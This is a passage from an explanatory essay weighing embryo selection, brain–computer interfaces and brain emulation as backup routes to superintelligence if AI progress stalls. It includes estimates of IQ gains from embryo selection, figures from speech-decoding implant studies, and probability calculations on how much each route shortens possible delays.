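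1.54 × 7.5 × *r*

The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 7.5 points is the standard deviation they assumed among embryos with the same parents. The last term, *r*, is the correlation between the predicted and actual differences. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports the 11.5 points in their table, which assumes perfect prediction (*r* = 1). Each additional embryo adds less, so a hundred would give only about 19 points.

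Real scores predict much less. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that selecting from ten embryos would gain at most about 9 IQ points using scores based on common genetic differences, and about 3 using the best score of 2016. Many embryos also fail to implant or don't survive storage, and allowing for such losses among real IVF patients cut the estimate to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* later estimated a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.5 in the formula. For comparison, a person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

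These are all predictions, because nobody has followed enough selected children to adulthood. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) notes that most of the evidence on screening embryos with polygenic scores comes from models rather than clinical outcomes. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026), which studied scores for breast cancer, adds that polygenic scores work less well among relatives than in the general population. This is a serious weakness for embryo selection, because the embryos are siblings.

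Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. Very large gains would need *iterated embryo selection*, in which a laboratory turns cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combines them into new embryos, and repeats the process. If each round took six months and added 6 points, ten rounds would add 60 points in five years. However, later rounds would probably add less, and the scores might not predict accurately for people so unlike those in the original data. According to the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells.

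If laboratories could start iterated selection in 2027, the first people it produced would turn 25 in the late 2050s. More money might speed up the laboratory work, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

Ethical objections could delay the route further. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) recounts criticisms that earlier embryo tests treat genes as if they fully explained a human being, and that choosing a child's sex can reinforce discrimination. Selecting for intelligence invites similar criticisms and might also widen the gap between rich and poor families. The child would bear any unforeseen health risks without having agreed to them. Supporters argue that a more capable population would bring benefits, including faster scientific progress. But IVF is demanding, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says that probably no more than about 10% of Americans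 would ever use it for this purpose.

### Connecting brains to computers

A *brain–computer interface* records signals from neurons, usually through implanted electrodes, and software translates them into commands. Some devices can also send signals back to the brain. These interfaces could lead to superintelligence if the connection were good enough for a person to think together with a computer or with other people.

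In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a faster connection between brain and computer would achieve little. The eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second, and people are limited mainly by how fast they can make sense of information. A healthy person can also use a screen and keyboard without the risks of surgery. A computer couldn't simply load knowledge into a brain, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

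Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, argues that output is the bottleneck because people type and speak so slowly. But in 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister at Caltech estimated that people perform tasks such as typing, speaking and playing video games at only about ten bits a second, while their senses take in about a billion. If thought itself is that slow, a faster output channel would transmit little more information.

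A better reply to Bostrom is that brains adapt, so someone who lived with an implant for years might learn to use it almost as an extra part of the brain. Nobody has shown this for abstract thought. The most promising subjects would be children, because their brains adapt most easily, but they can't consent to unnecessary surgery.

In clinical studies so far, brain–computer interfaces have restored lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, at 62 words a minute. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size. Their patient, who also had ALS, communicated at about 32 words a minute, compared with about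 160 in ordinary conversation.

These results are valuable to patients, but the hardest step is making a healthy person think better, and progress in decoding speech may not help much with that. The hardware is also limited. Schons says implanted chips usually record up to about 1,000 neurons, and the electrodes damage tissue as they go in.

### What could block these routes along with AI

| Route | Shared with AI | Largely separate from AI |
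|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Chips, memory and AI software for tracing neurons | Microscopes, tissue preparation and experiments on neurons |
| Genetic selection | Data analysis, with modest computing needs | IVF, stem-cell research and the time children take to grow up |
| Brain–computer interfaces | AI software for decoding signals, and some investors | Electrodes, surgery and medical trials |

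Brain emulation is a good backup route to superintelligence if AI stalls because researchers lack an essential idea about intelligence, since emulation would copy a design that already works. Such a stall might help emulation by making chips cheaper and freeing researchers and investors to try something else. Emulation is a poor backup in a long chip shortage, because there would be no hardware to run a human emulation on, although the earlier work of mapping brains and studying neurons would suffer less.

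Of the three routes, genetic selection depends least on further progress in computing, because it could continue with today's computers. It is also the slowest and faces its own political and ethical obstacles. Brain–computer interfaces rely on AI for decoding, but existing decoding software would keep working if AI stopped improving. However, interfaces may never lead to superintelligence.

### Backups that arrive too late

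If AI has a 30% chance of making no progress over the next decade, and emulation has an independent 2% chance of being able to take its place in that time, emulation lowers the risk of a decade without results only from 30% to 29.4%. Progress on emulating fly and mouse brains would technically prevent a stall, because superintelligence would still be getting nearer, but it would not replace AI, just as the slower fusion designs did not replace the tokamak.

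Over a century, the same route could matter much more. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of never reaching superintelligence and emulation has a 50% chance of never reaching it. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 5%, half the risk with AI alone. If half of AI's 10% risk came from something that would also stop emulation, such as a lasting ban on both, the chance that both fail would be 7.5%.

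A slow backup also shortens only the longest delays. Suppose AI is equally likely to stall for 10, 20 or 40 years, and emulation would be ready in 30. Emulation then shortens only the 40-year stall, to 30 years, which lowers the average delay from about 23 years to 20. These routes therefore matter to someone worried that superintelligence will never arrive, but they should hardly affect a forecast for 2035.

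### When the routes help each other

AI could make brain emulation arrive much sooner. The memo argues that emulation probably won't come before human-level AI, but could follow about a year or more later if very advanced AI took over the research. AI could design experiments and trace neurons, but technicians or robots would still have to grow cells, prepare tissue and test the method on mice. Schons is more doubtful that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent physical steps.

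AI would speed up brain emulation most when AI itself was progressing well and no backup was needed, so this help has limited value as insurance. Some of the benefit would remain if AI progress stalled, however. Tools such as PATHFINDER already exist, so emulation would be in a better position if AI stopped improving today than if it had stopped in 2014.

These routes seem likely to help AI less than AI helps them. The memo estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience now contributes little to AI. Smarter researchers could matter more, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 6 IQ points, about 3.5 times as many would score above 145. If only a tenth of children did, the number would rise by about 25%. This assumes that higher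 scores would lead to better research, and research would not benefit for at least 25 years.

The slow routes would be most useful if governments deliberately halted AI development but let the other research continue, and if the halt lasted long enough for that research to finish. If the halt had a constant chance of collapsing each year and lasted ten years on average, it would have only an 8% chance of lasting 25 years, which is roughly what Schons's optimistic timetable requires. If governments let very advanced AI work on emulation during the halt and the research took one year, the chance of the halt lasting long enough would be about 90%.
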